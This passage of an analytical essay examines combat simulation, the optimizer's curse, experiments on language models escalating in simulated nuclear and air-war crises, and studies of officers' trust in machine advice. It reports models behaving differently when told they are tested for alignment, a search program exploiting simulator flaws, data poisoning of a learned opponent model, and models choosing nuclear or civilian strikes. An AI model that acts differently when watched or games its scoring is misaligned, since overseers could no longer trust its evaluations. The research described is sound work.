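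Blue's recovery is even weaker evidence. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) reports that the umpires counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship, because that number let Blue carry on. A retired naval officer rechecked the losses after another flaw was found, which had stopped Blue's missiles from hitting missiles launched by aircraft. Removing every hit by an air-launched missile saved one cruiser. Later in the exercise, Blue fired 67 more of its newest interceptors than would have existed by then.

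From 29 July, the exercise director bypassed Van Riper and gave orders directly to Red's forces. Controllers had Red switch on air-defence radars so that Blue could find and destroy them, and they scripted the surrender of two islands that Blue lacked the strength to take. Kernan had practical reasons, since the transport aircraft for the live landing were available for only 36 hours. That justifies restarting the exercise, but not treating what followed as a test. The command admitted in its final report, which Zenko quotes, that "the end state was scripted". Kernan did tell reporters that two of the four main concepts were not yet ready.

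Despite these flaws, the exercise showed that Blue overlooked information it already had, and this lesson does not depend on how the software modelled missiles. Blue's intelligence staff had noted that Red was practising simultaneous strikes on a major American ship, but Blue still did not expect one. Blue also assumed that once it bombed Red's communications, Red would turn to mobile and satellite phones that Blue could intercept. Red instead used couriers and signalled to aircraft with lights from the control towers, methods covered in Blue's database.

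Letting the opponent act freely is a good remedy only if the organisers will accept losing. The public learned of the scripting because Van Riper's complaint leaked to the press within weeks, but his full report stayed secret until 2024, when the National Security Archive (2024) announced its partial release. If someone quietly adjusts a software opponent until the favoured plan wins, there may be no opposing commander to object.

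### False and planted data

Even a perfect simulation gives a bad answer if it starts from false information. At the river, the enemy might park inflatable tanks two hours from the bridging site and hide the real reserve in a wood twenty minutes away. Every run of Upstream would then start with the reserve's tanks in the wrong place.

The usual defence against decoys is to check one source against another. If a decoy has a 10% chance of fooling each of three sensors, and the chances are independent, it fools all three once in a thousand attempts. But if all three are thermal cameras, an inflatable tank with a heater inside may fool them all for the same reason. The chance of fooling all three then stays close to 10%, a hundred times higher than if the chances were independent, and the software may report high confidence because three sources agree.

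An enemy can also target the data that software learns from, a tactic called data poisoning. Suppose that for a month the enemy's reserve drives north whenever a brigade drone flies over it. An opponent model trained on those reports will learn this pattern, and on the night of the crossing the reserve can go south. Gallitelli cites Swedish defence research to argue that one test before deployment is not enough to find such weaknesses. Gallitelli therefore recommends specialist teams that keep attacking their own side's system, though these teams can find only the tricks they think of.

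An enemy can deceive without using false information. Van Riper reports that Red repeatedly used its real chemical weapons as bait, drawing Blue's troops into fights on ground where Red was ready for them. A planning program that gives a high score for destroying such weapons would be easy to lure this way, especially if the enemy had worked out how it scores.

### Testing a model against real wars

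Engineers distinguish between verifying a model (checking that the program does what its designers intended) and validating it (checking that its results are close enough to reality for a particular use). Weather forecasters can validate a model every day, but combat modelers have far fewer chances to do so, because each battle happens once, the records are incomplete, the weapons change before the next war, and nobody finds out how the rejected plan would have gone. Davis and Blumenthal prefer the word "evaluation" because "validation" suggests a certainty that combat models cannot have.

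Paul Davis of the research organisation RAND and Donald Blumenthal, an adviser to the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, had both built models of this kind. They complained that the Pentagon spent heavily on faster computers, better displays and links between models, but very little on checking whether the models' assumptions were true. They wrote that the models stood on "a base of sand". Organisations often accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one, only faster, or because a senior officer found its results believable.

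Davis and Blumenthal gave two examples of the consequences. When NATO asked in 1989 how few divisions could still defend its front, analysts' answers ranged from 15 to 45, and those presenting them did not at first mention the disagreement. In November 1990, as the United States considered attacking Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most analysts were using models designed almost entirely to simulate American forces on the defensive. Davis and Blumenthal proposed an Office of Military Science to sponsor historical research and publish comparisons between models. They did not want the office to certify models centrally because they thought that would lead to "bureaucratic mischief".

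Others had said similar things before. In 1980 the GAO, the U.S. government's auditor, described the scientific understanding of conventional war as "in a relatively primitive state". The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) quotes the RAND analyst John Stockfisch, who in 1975 called for a major shift of talent from building models to gathering evidence. The institute thought the problem remained, though it does the kind of historical research it recommends. Three analysts published a partial rebuttal in the journal *Phalanx* in 2018. Davis wrote in 2010 that his advice on uncertainty and soft factors still went against common practice. Drones and systems such as Ukraine's Delta presumably record far more of a battle than anyone could in 1991, so the evidence should be improving, but someone still has to collect it and compare it with the models.

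The most sustained attempts to use past battles come from Dupuy and his successors. Christopher Lawrence, who now heads the Dupuy Institute, used a database of 752 battles fought between 1904 and 1991 and found that force ratios and casualty estimates help explain results. But Davis and Blumenthal see no relationship in the historical data between the raw ratio of numbers and who wins. They see a pattern only after a model adjusts the numbers for terrain, preparation, organisation and training.

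The adjustment makes the test less convincing than it looks. If an analyst estimates an army's quality from how well it fought in a battle, the model will fit that battle whatever happened. A fair test would set the numbers using some battles and then use them to predict others. Davis and Blumenthal accept that the models are sometimes better at describing a battle afterwards than at predicting it, because important values are often unknown beforehand. There is hardly any data on some parts of combat. According to The Dupuy Institute, only two known studies since 1954 have examined when units break off a fight, yet most combat models need a rule for it.

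### Why the best score is too high

Suppose software tests many plans that are all equally good, each with a true success rate of 60%. It runs each plan 100 times, so chance moves each score up or down by a typical amount, the standard deviation *s*, of about five percentage points. The plan at the top of the list will be one that had good luck. With a normal (bell-shaped) distribution of errors, its average advantage depends only on *s* and the number of plans:

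| Equally good plans tested | Average excess in the best score | Best score if the truth is 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85*s* | 64% |
| 10 | 1.5*s* | 68% |
| 100 | 2.5*s* | 73% |
| 1,000 | 3.2*s* | 76% |

Chen and Tyler (1999) closely approximate the excess for *n* plans as Φ⁻¹(0.5264^(1/*n*)) standard deviations, where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the bell curve. A human staff that compares three courses of action also overestimates its favourite, but software that searches a thousand overestimates its favourite by almost four times as much.

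Smith and Winkler named the effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) and showed that it appears even when every individual estimate is unbiased. Gelman explains in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the choice itself may be sound and only the estimate of its value too high. But the colonel also needs an accurate estimate, because a commander who would accept a 76% chance of success might ask the division for more time if the figure were 60%.

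The choice can also go wrong when the simulation scores some plans more accurately than others, because the search favours plans with large scoring errors. Suppose a conventional plan would succeed 65% of the time, and the simulation estimates this to within about two percentage points. Ten unusual plans would each succeed 55% of the time, but their scores are off by about ten points because there is little data on them. The highest score among the ten will average about 70%, and it will exceed the conventional plan's score roughly four times in five.

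Retesting takes little computation and corrects for the part of the error that is due to chance. The staff runs the winning plan again with new random numbers and reports only the new result, which in the first example will be about 60%. If the staff retests the top 20 plans and picks the best, it has made another selection and needs another fresh set of runs.

Smith and Winkler suggest a different correction, which moves each score towards the result expected beforehand. Suppose crossings of this kind usually succeed 60% of the time, real plans vary by about five points, and the simulation's error is also about five points. Then half of any apparent advantage over 60% is probably luck, and a score of 76% should count as 68%. This correction requires some knowledge of how much real plans vary, which planners seldom have in war.

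Neither remedy removes an error that the simulation makes every time. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how large the remaining error can be. They created artificial data on placing refugees in cities, in which no method could do better than random placement. A standard procedure, which used the same predictive model to choose the placements and to evaluate them, gave an estimated rise in employment of around 60%. They also prove that training a second model on separate data to evaluate the placements does not guarantee an accurate estimate, because both models can be wrong in the same direction. Their preferred check uses real outcomes from past decisions made at random, which armies lack because they do not choose battle plans at random.

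### How a search exploits a flaw

A search program cannot distinguish a good tactic from one that exploits a mistake in the simulator, since both raise the score. In the river simulation, the drone passes exactly every half hour. A program that can schedule the engineers minute by minute may have them work for 25 minutes, hide under the trees while the drone passes, and then start again. This cuts the chance of a sighting from 74% to zero, so the plan ranks first, but a real drone operator does not keep to such an exact schedule.

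A plan that exploits a simulated drone's regular passes would succeed in every retest, because the drone keeps the same schedule in every run. Someone has to work out why the plan wins, change that feature of the simulation and run it again. If the advantage disappears when the drone's passes become irregular, the plan depended on the flaw. A second simulator written by different people may also reveal the flaw, unless both teams based their drone on the same handbook. After each repair, the search moves on to the next flaw, so a program that searches more thoroughly needs a better simulator.

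People also exploit the artificial features of simulations. Kernan complained that Van Riper "knew exactly when we were going to have to do certain things", because the live part of the exercise ran to a fixed schedule. Players can also learn a simulator's mistakes without noticing. Davis and Blumenthal describe wargames that averaged the terrain over large areas, from which officers "learned" that passable regions were impassable. A person may become suspicious of a trick that works too well, but a search program will keep using it unless somebody has written a check for it.

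### What simulations are still good for

A staff that refuses to use a simulation still uses a model. When the intelligence officer says that the enemy reserve will arrive in two hours and then attack, the forecast relies on a movement rule and an opponent model, neither of which anyone has validated. Davis and Blumenthal count the old rule of thumb that an attacker needs three times the defender's strength as a model. They add that even a headquarters display depends on one, since somebody decided what a commander needs to see. Writing the assumptions into a program at least lets other people read and dispute them. Davis and Blumenthal call it "a mere excuse for sloppy thinking" when officers quote Clausewitz to reject all calculation.

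Comparing two plans also requires less accuracy than predicting the outcome of either. If the simulation makes enemy gunners too good, it will probably lower the scores of both Direct and Upstream without changing which ranks higher. But errors do not cancel when they affect one plan more than the other. A wrong figure for the drone distorts the score of Upstream, which needs hours of bridge-building in the open, much more than that of Helicopter.

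If Upstream wins when the drone has a 10% chance of a sighting and loses when it has 20%, the colonel has learned that the choice depends on one drone, and can send someone to shoot it down or keep the engineers under smoke. That is useful even though the simulation has not predicted the battle and neither figure may be right. Despite his warnings, Gallitelli calls such calculations indispensable for judging whether a force is large enough for its task. He wants planning software to report ranges and confidence levels instead of a single score. Davis and Blumenthal likewise wanted commanders to explore with models and stop treating them as "answer machines", a habit that a ranked list with one plan at the top encourages.

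## How language models choose in simulated crises

A staff that uses a language model to write its plans may also use it to command the simulated enemy, in which case the model's habits affect both the plan and its test. If the model tends to answer every setback with more force, it will write heavy-handed plans and play an enemy that hits back harder than the real one would. Most public experiments on these habits concern national leaders in nuclear crises. Their decisions are very different from those of a brigade commander at a river, but the experiments show how models choose when an opponent pushes back.

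### The standard experiment

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) set the pattern for much of the later work with *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. Elbaum and Panter (2025) partly repeated the experiment and describe it in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. Eight copies of one language model each led a country with its own history and objectives. On each simulated day, every copy read a description of the world and chose actions from a list of 27, ranging from peace talks to nuclear attack. A language model then summarized the results, and that summary became the next day's description. Each game lasted 14 days, and the researchers ran each set-up ten times because a model's answers vary.

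Every action had an escalation score, from −2 for steps such as disarmament to 60 for nuclear escalation. It takes 30 peace offers to cancel out one nuclear attack, so rare choices can dominate a game's total.

Rivera and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama 2 and GPT-4-Base. GPT-4-Base had not been through the usual later training, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer rewards the kind they prefer. All five models escalated at first, none de-escalated over the course of a game, and the researchers found no predictable pattern in when they escalated. GPT-4-Base escalated the most. These models are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest, but researchers still use the study's design.

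Elbaum and Panter ran the game with Mistral-7B, a small model they chose because it had little safety training. They first changed its temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses words. Lowering the temperature almost to zero cut the average escalation score by 48%. Asking the model to think privately about ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57% and eliminated nuclear attacks.

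The temperature result suggests that much of the escalation was due to chance. Because scores run from −2 to 60, a model that picks actions at random will look warlike. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security work are premature. But their evidence comes from one small model, and they did not measure whether the countries achieved their objectives, so a leader who gave up everything would score very well.

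### Payne's nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two invented nuclear powers, one with better nuclear weapons and the other with a larger army. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides' actions took effect simultaneously. The models chose from 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital, and saw descriptions of the actions but not the numbers that ranked them. The tournament had 21 games and 329 turns.

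By Payne's count, 95% of the games included tactical nuclear use, meaning strikes with the smaller weapons intended for military targets. Later writers usually quote this figure. In 76% of the games, at least one side went as far as threatening a strategic strike, the kind that destroys cities. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something. The mildest action any model chose was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of actions.

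| Model | Its games with tactical nuclear use | Games won, no deadline | Games won, with deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 25% | 38% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0% | 75% |

GPT-5.2 changed most under a deadline. It reached the level of tactical nuclear use in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. In one game with a deadline, it held back for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that it would keep to conventional forces. On turn 19 of 20, GPT-5.2 ordered several nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets". A rule that simulates accidents then turned them into an all-out attack. A staff that had tested GPT-5.2 only in games without a deadline would have misjudged how it might plan for a colonel with a 24-hour deadline.

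Payne acknowledges that the deadline may not be the whole cause, because the scenarios with deadlines also had different stories. In one, each side was told that the enemy was about to launch and that "success requires decisive nuclear action". In another, the leader was told that defeat would mean the end of the regime and prison or execution.

The rules also favoured escalation. Each turn, the side that took the more extreme action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a side with a big enough lead won the game. Threats to destroy cities had limited effect on territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. The models did not see the scoring numbers, but they saw the result of every turn and could learn from it. A side that made a concession lost territory and gained nothing, which helps explain why the models made no concessions.

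There are two more reasons to treat the 95% figure with caution. Payne's counts include actions that the accident rule made more extreme, such as both of GPT-5.2's all-out attacks. Payne also seems to count every action ranked above a tactical strike as nuclear use, although two of those actions are threats.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, gives a very different impression. It put 151 expert-written scenarios to eight models, including GPT-5.2, and collected about 380,000 answers. Half of the scenarios were about escalation and offered five options, from no escalation to nuclear use. In these scenarios, every model chose nuclear use in less than 2% of its answers, but chose nuclear threats in 8% to 22%, depending on the model.

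Part of the gap between 2% and 95% arises because Jensen and colleagues count single answers, whereas Payne counts whole games. Those games averaged about 16 turns with two players, or 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of being a nuclear strike, about 47% of such games (1 − 0.98³¹) would include at least one. The rest presumably comes from the rules, the scenarios and the pressure of an opponent who retaliates.

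The benchmark also shows that a model can give different answers to the same question, so a commander who asks only once won't see the range of its recommendations. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

### Strikes on civilian targets

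In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) adapted Rivera's design to study the choice of targets, which is closer to a headquarters' work. Six copies of a model led unnamed countries through 14 turns of an air war, and each could take three actions per turn from a list of 30. Fifteen of these actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, which serve both soldiers and civilians, and five on civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps.

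Drinkall ran 90 simulations, ten for each of three models in each of three regions (the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East). To measure how many civilian deaths a model would tolerate, Drinkall gave each type of strike on a civilian or dual-use target an expected death toll, averaged from three real attacks of that kind. A strike on a power station counted as 10 deaths and one on a hospital as 210.

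| Result | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulations with any civilian strike | About two-thirds | About one-third | About one-sixth |
| Civilian strikes per simulation | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per simulation | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |

The average expected death toll of a civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. The choice of model mattered more than the region. Llama was significantly more likely than either of the other models to order at least one civilian strike in a simulation, but its number of civilian strikes differed significantly only from Gemini's. All three models now have successors.

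If every country used all its actions, for a total of 252 per simulation, choosing at random from the menu would have produced 42 strikes on civilian targets and 42 on dual-use ones. Compared with this baseline, even Llama strongly avoided civilian targets, but it avoided dual-use targets much less. This suggests some restraint, but not enough for a planning tool, because the law of war forbids all attacks on civilian targets.

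The strikes also came in clusters. Dividing the averages by the share of simulations with any civilian strike gives about five per affected simulation for each model. One possible reason is that the countries read about each other's attacks and retaliated. Drinkall suggests that a menu in which half the options were strikes may have encouraged aggression.

### Models that found a way out

League and Dawson, two analysts at the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, expected to see the same behaviour but at first did not. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes three versions of a crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. The models wrote their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu. In the first version, the models also set their own goals, and they avoided war but carried out some nuclear demonstrations.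 In the second, Red had extra tactical nuclear weapons, and the two sides again backed away, this time without demonstrations. In the third, League and Dawson told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the game turned nuclear.

This evidence is thin, as the two analysts acknowledge. They ran each version only a few times and do not name the model. But letting a model write its moves in free text evidently does not prevent escalation, and giving it a goal may be enough to trigger it.

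The third version is the realistic one for military planning, because a headquarters is always given its mission. The colonel, for example, has orders to seize the crossing. The result also matters for the simulated enemy, whose goal the brigade's intelligence section has to guess. If "hold the bank" and "destroy the brigade at any cost" produce very different opponents, the wording of the enemy's goal may affect Upstream's success rate more than any figure for gunnery.

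### Comparisons with people

Payne, Drinkall and Jensen's team had no human players, so their results cannot show that models escalate more than people would. Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) compared models with people in *LLMs as Strategic Actors*. They gave six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same briefings and menus of options that groups of American MBA students had used in four crisis exercises, on the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire.

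In the first round, the models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time. Only the three geopolitical exercises had a second round, in which agreement fell to between 16% and 33%. Each choice had three to six options, so random guessing would have matched the students about 17% to 33% of the time. The models were therefore hardly better than random guessing in the second round, which suggests they would be poor at playing a human enemy. The students as well as the models chose more severe actions in the second round.

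Comparing models with students may not show how they differ from generals. According to Payne, a 2024 study by Lamparth and colleagues put national-security experts and models through the same U.S.–China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. Jensen and colleagues, citing the same work, write only that the models "can be" more aggressive. The study tested models that are now old.

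People may also escalate more readily when a computer runs the game. A Stanford HAI policy brief on the work by Rivera's team cites a 2021 study that found more nuclear use in heavily automated wargames. One possible reason, for which Drinkall cites Emery (probably the same study), is that an abstract game hides the harm a decision would do to people.

### Why models escalate

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, blame the training text. The classic books on nuclear strategy are about threats and resolve, and far less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and they voice their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them.

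Some evidence suggests that what models learn in training affects how they choose. GPT-4-Base, the model closest to its raw training text, escalated most in Rivera's games, although a model without the later training may just be more erratic. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, kept the game the same and varied only the language. According to Jensen and colleagues, some models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The goal and the available actions can't explain that difference, so it must come from something the models learned, though not necessarily from books on strategy.

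The later training also seems to matter. Payne hypothesizes that training on human ratings explains GPT-5.2's restraint in games without a deadline, and that enough pressure can overcome that restraint. Panda and Reddie credit Payne with nearly the opposite idea, that such training makes models escalate. Models also behaved differently under identical rules. In Payne's scenario about keeping allies, two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns without going beyond a nuclear warning, while Claude and Gemini threatened cities within 16 turns.

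But training text alone cannot explain why League and Dawson's models found a way out twice and then failed to when Red was given a goal. Goals probably explain more, at least in long games. Mentioning high stakes has a smaller effect when models answer single questions. When Jensen and colleagues added sentences saying that the country's survival was in danger and a nuclear strike was possible, the share of nuclear threats and strikes rose significantly for only three of the eight models, by at most 8 percentage points.

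The evidence on how the list of options affects models' choices is weaker. Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. In the escalation scenarios, models chose it in 12 of 64 answers. Across all types of scenario, most of the alternatives they proposed were close to what they usually chose from the list, so the original list had left out little that they would choose. This doesn't settle whether listing a nuclear strike makes models more likely to choose it, because the strike stayed on the list.

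Models may also respond to signs that they are in a test or a game. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including newer versions of all three that Payne used, to rate their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100. The average rating was 21. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" lowered it to 7, and every model's average fell. The chance of success had the largest influence on the ratings of 17 models without that sentence, while civilian deaths had the largest influence on 12 when it was added.

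Touchent found that presenting a decision as a game can have the opposite effect. Several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model in a headquarters may receive neither cue, so its behaviour could differ from both sets of results.

### An experiment to separate the causes

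League and Dawson propose using one fixed version of one model in one scenario, and varying only the goals and the form of the moves. That gives four combinations, and the existing studies roughly fill three of them:

| | Model sets its own goal | Researchers give it a goal |
|---|---|---|
| **Free-text moves** | League and Dawson's first two versions: no war | Their third version: nuclear use |
| **Menu of moves** | Missing | Payne: nuclear use in 95% of games |

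The missing test would give models a menu of actions without telling them to win. Models should stay fairly peaceful in that test if goals cause the escalation, but should also turn to nuclear weapons there if the menu causes it. Jensen's benchmark comes closest, since its models had to recommend an action from a menu rather than win, and they rarely chose nuclear use. But it had no opponent and lasted only one turn.

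League and Dawson think a few hundred runs would be enough, and that seems right. Suppose the true rates of nuclear use in two combinations were 20% and 40%. With five runs of each, chance could easily hide or reverse the difference. With 100 of each, the difference would be about three times the typical chance error. If moves are written as free text, someone has to judge how severe each one is, and should do so without knowing which combination it came from.

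The four combinations would not properly test the training-text explanation, because one model has only one training history. To test it, researchers would need to compare versions of a model before and after its later training, or train one version on extra writing about restraint and ending wars. They should also run some games without Payne's rule that the more extreme action gains territory, and some with Chupilkin's sentence about testing. Having people play the same four combinations would show how much of the escalation comes from the game and how much from the models.

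A staff could do a small version of this with its own software. It would keep Upstream and the river the same, give the simulated enemy commander two or three plausible goals in different words, and see whether the plan still wins. It would have to repeat the check with every new model.

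## How officers use machine recommendations

A commander can sign every order and still have little influence on what the orders contain.

Suppose the software first shows the colonel at the river a plan called Upstream, with a neat map and the top score. The colonel's new ideas will then tend to be changes to Upstream, such as more boats or an earlier start. Psychologists call this anchoring. A colonel who began with an empty map might have asked whether the brigade could cross somewhere else.

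Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, makes officers less likely to move away from the first option they see. It causes errors of commission, when an officer follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, when an officer overlooks a problem because no alert appeared.

The list of options can also narrow the choice. If a search program discards a plan because it scores badly on a measure the colonel cares little about, the colonel never sees that plan, even after carefully comparing those on the list. Human staffs discard plans too, but the colonel can ask the operations officer which plans the staff discarded and why.

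People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's advice that is better than their own judgement. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) reports that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

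### The time budget

In the Air Force's DASH-2 trial, a staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and the software wrote ten in about eight seconds. If an officer spends more than about 95 seconds checking each of the ten, writing and checking them takes longer than the staff needed to write its three. That is not long to find subtle mistakes, which take more expertise to correct than obvious ones, according to Breaking Defense.

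| Way of working | Writing | Checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff write three plans | 16 min | Partly done while writing | 16 min |
| Software writes ten, officer checks all | 8 sec | 20 min | About 20 min |
| Software writes ten, officer checks the top three | 8 sec | 6 min | About 6 min |
| Staff write one, software writes ten, officer checks five of them | About 5½ min | 10 min | About 15½ min |

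Most people under pressure would check only the three top-ranked options, which saves ten minutes but lets the software's ranking determine which options a person reads. The problem gets worse as the software generates more options. Two of the DASH-2 tools each generated about 300 per problem, and checking them all at two minutes each would take ten hours.

An officer could instead work down the list and take the first plan that passes a check. Suppose 30% of the plans are invalid, as with one DASH-2 tool, and a two-minute check catches half of the invalid ones without ever rejecting a valid one. The officer will accept a plan in less than two and a half minutes on average, but about 18% of accepted plans will be invalid (0.15 ÷ 0.85). If the check catches nine invalid plans in ten, the figure falls to about 4%. The share of invalid plans accepted therefore depends heavily on the officer's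 skill at checking, which is harder to measure than the software's speed.

*The Machine Staff*, an October 2026 commentary in War on the Rocks, argues that quickly reviewing a polished recommendation is a different mental task from writing one. Staff who have written a plan themselves know what they assumed and why, though their plan may contain just as many mistakes as a machine's.

The brigade can easily spare 20 minutes, but a proper check of a brigade plan includes a wargame. If each wargame takes an hour, ten plans would use up ten of the brigade's 24 hours. The colonel would do better to ask for three plans that differ from one another.

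### "The machine said it was okay"

Wilcox and Metcalf (2026), in *AI Command and Staff*, describe a game at the U.S. Army War College on 18 July 2025 in which a team of officers had such a tool. The players were taking a course for the staffs that plan Army operations across a whole region. Their tool was Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran OpenAI's GPT-4o on a classified network.

The organisers at first discouraged the team from using Donovan because of what had happened in earlier experiments. Once the organisers permitted it, the players immediately asked Donovan for a plan. The plan looked sound but did not account for resource limits. The players noticed this half an hour into the game, and one responded, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf think the team nearly lost the game because of the delay in changing the plan.

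A rule-based planner with a list of the team's resources could have caught this flaw, so better software would probably have prevented it. The player's response is more worrying because it came after the team had found the mistake.

In an exercise on 1 July, new Army strategists wrote American policy proposals in response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the machine's first recommendation, so they had not simply adopted it. But the facilitator pointed out that the students had left out Taiwan, which was also missing from the machine's output and from the scenario.

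Wilcox and Metcalf take this as evidence that generative AI cannot reason abductively, by which they mean making inferences about problems without precedent. The example doesn't support such a broad claim. Americans who write about conflict with China often discuss Taiwan, so a model trained on their writing had plenty of precedent. More likely, nobody asked the model what the discussion had missed. The exercise does show how a person and a machine can share a blind spot, which comparing their answers won't reveal.

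Wilcox and Metcalf call the evidence from the two games "anecdotal and experiential", and say it indicates how people are likely to use these systems without training or better models. Teams without AI also stick to bad first plans, but Wilcox and Metcalf don't report how often.

### Experiments on trust

Controlled experiments can measure how often people defer to a machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shapes of their wings and tails. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. In most rounds, an adviser then gave an opinion and the person could revise their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had finished its testing and training, and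 whether its advice was right.

In Horowitz and Kahn's study, people changed their answers 23% of the time. When the adviser was an AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those in the middle and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this.

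However, participants were sometimes right to change their answers, because the advice was often correct. The average participant also got only 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to listen to advice. The curve therefore shows how readily people defer to AI, but not how often they are wrong to do so.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much more deference. Participants saw eight images in about five seconds, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot agreed or disagreed at random. They then answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers reminded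 them that mistakes could kill children.

| | First experiment (135 people) | Second experiment (423 people, online) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before the robot's opinion | 72% | 65% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58% | 67% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 54% | 41% |

The robot had told participants that it could be wrong. Its appearance made little difference. Even a plain machine that gave its opinion in a text box persuaded people to reverse 65% of their answers. People who kept their answers had been more confident in them from the start.

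It was reasonable to give the robot's opinion some weight. Participants never learned whether they or the robot had been right, and in the second experiment they rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. If it was better, changing their answers would often have been sensible. Their mistake was to assume, without evidence, that the robot was competent. The participants were not soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military targeting.

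### Military participants

People with military training have deferred less. Kahn and colleagues gave the aircraft test to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9% of the time and the civilians 9.0%. These figures understate the risk because they include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8% of the time and civilians 18%, after adjusting for differences between the groups.

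Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of rounds and civilians in 45.1%, and conclude that aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups. These figures probably overstate aversion. If about half of the advice was correct, cadets would have had to reject nearly nine-tenths of the correct advice to reach 44% of all rounds. More likely, the count includes cadets who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

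The difference in automation bias is more convincing, though training may not be the only cause. The cadets took the test in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets also identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the civilians, so they had better reason to trust their own judgment. The adjusted estimates account for practice scores, but perhaps not for every related difference between the groups.

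In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues found that trainee officers hardly used machine recommendations. They showed 81 Australian trainees clips in which a stranger, carrying what might be a weapon or something harmless such as a camera, approached friendly soldiers, and asked them to decide whether to shoot. Some clips had labels like those of image-recognition software, and some of the labels were wrong. Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference.

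In one set of clips, trainees made the wrong choice more often when the stranger carried a camera than when he carried a rifle, so correct labels could have prevented some mistakes. The trainees may have ignored the labels altogether because the researchers had warned them that labels might be wrong. With only 81 people, the experiment could also have missed a modest effect.

The largest of these military studies is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. They built a replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, according to the abstract that Schneier (2026) reprints in *AI for Military Support*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike based on information from human intelligence officers than on information from the system, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral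 damage. Shereshevsky (2026), in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, reports that more detailed information eliminated this gap and that the team found no automation bias.

This is good evidence against the idea that soldiers approve whatever a machine suggests. But the study mainly compared human and machine sources, so it doesn't show whether participants could tell good recommendations from bad ones. If explanations make people approve more strikes, that is an improvement only when those strikes should be approved. Shereshevsky also cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

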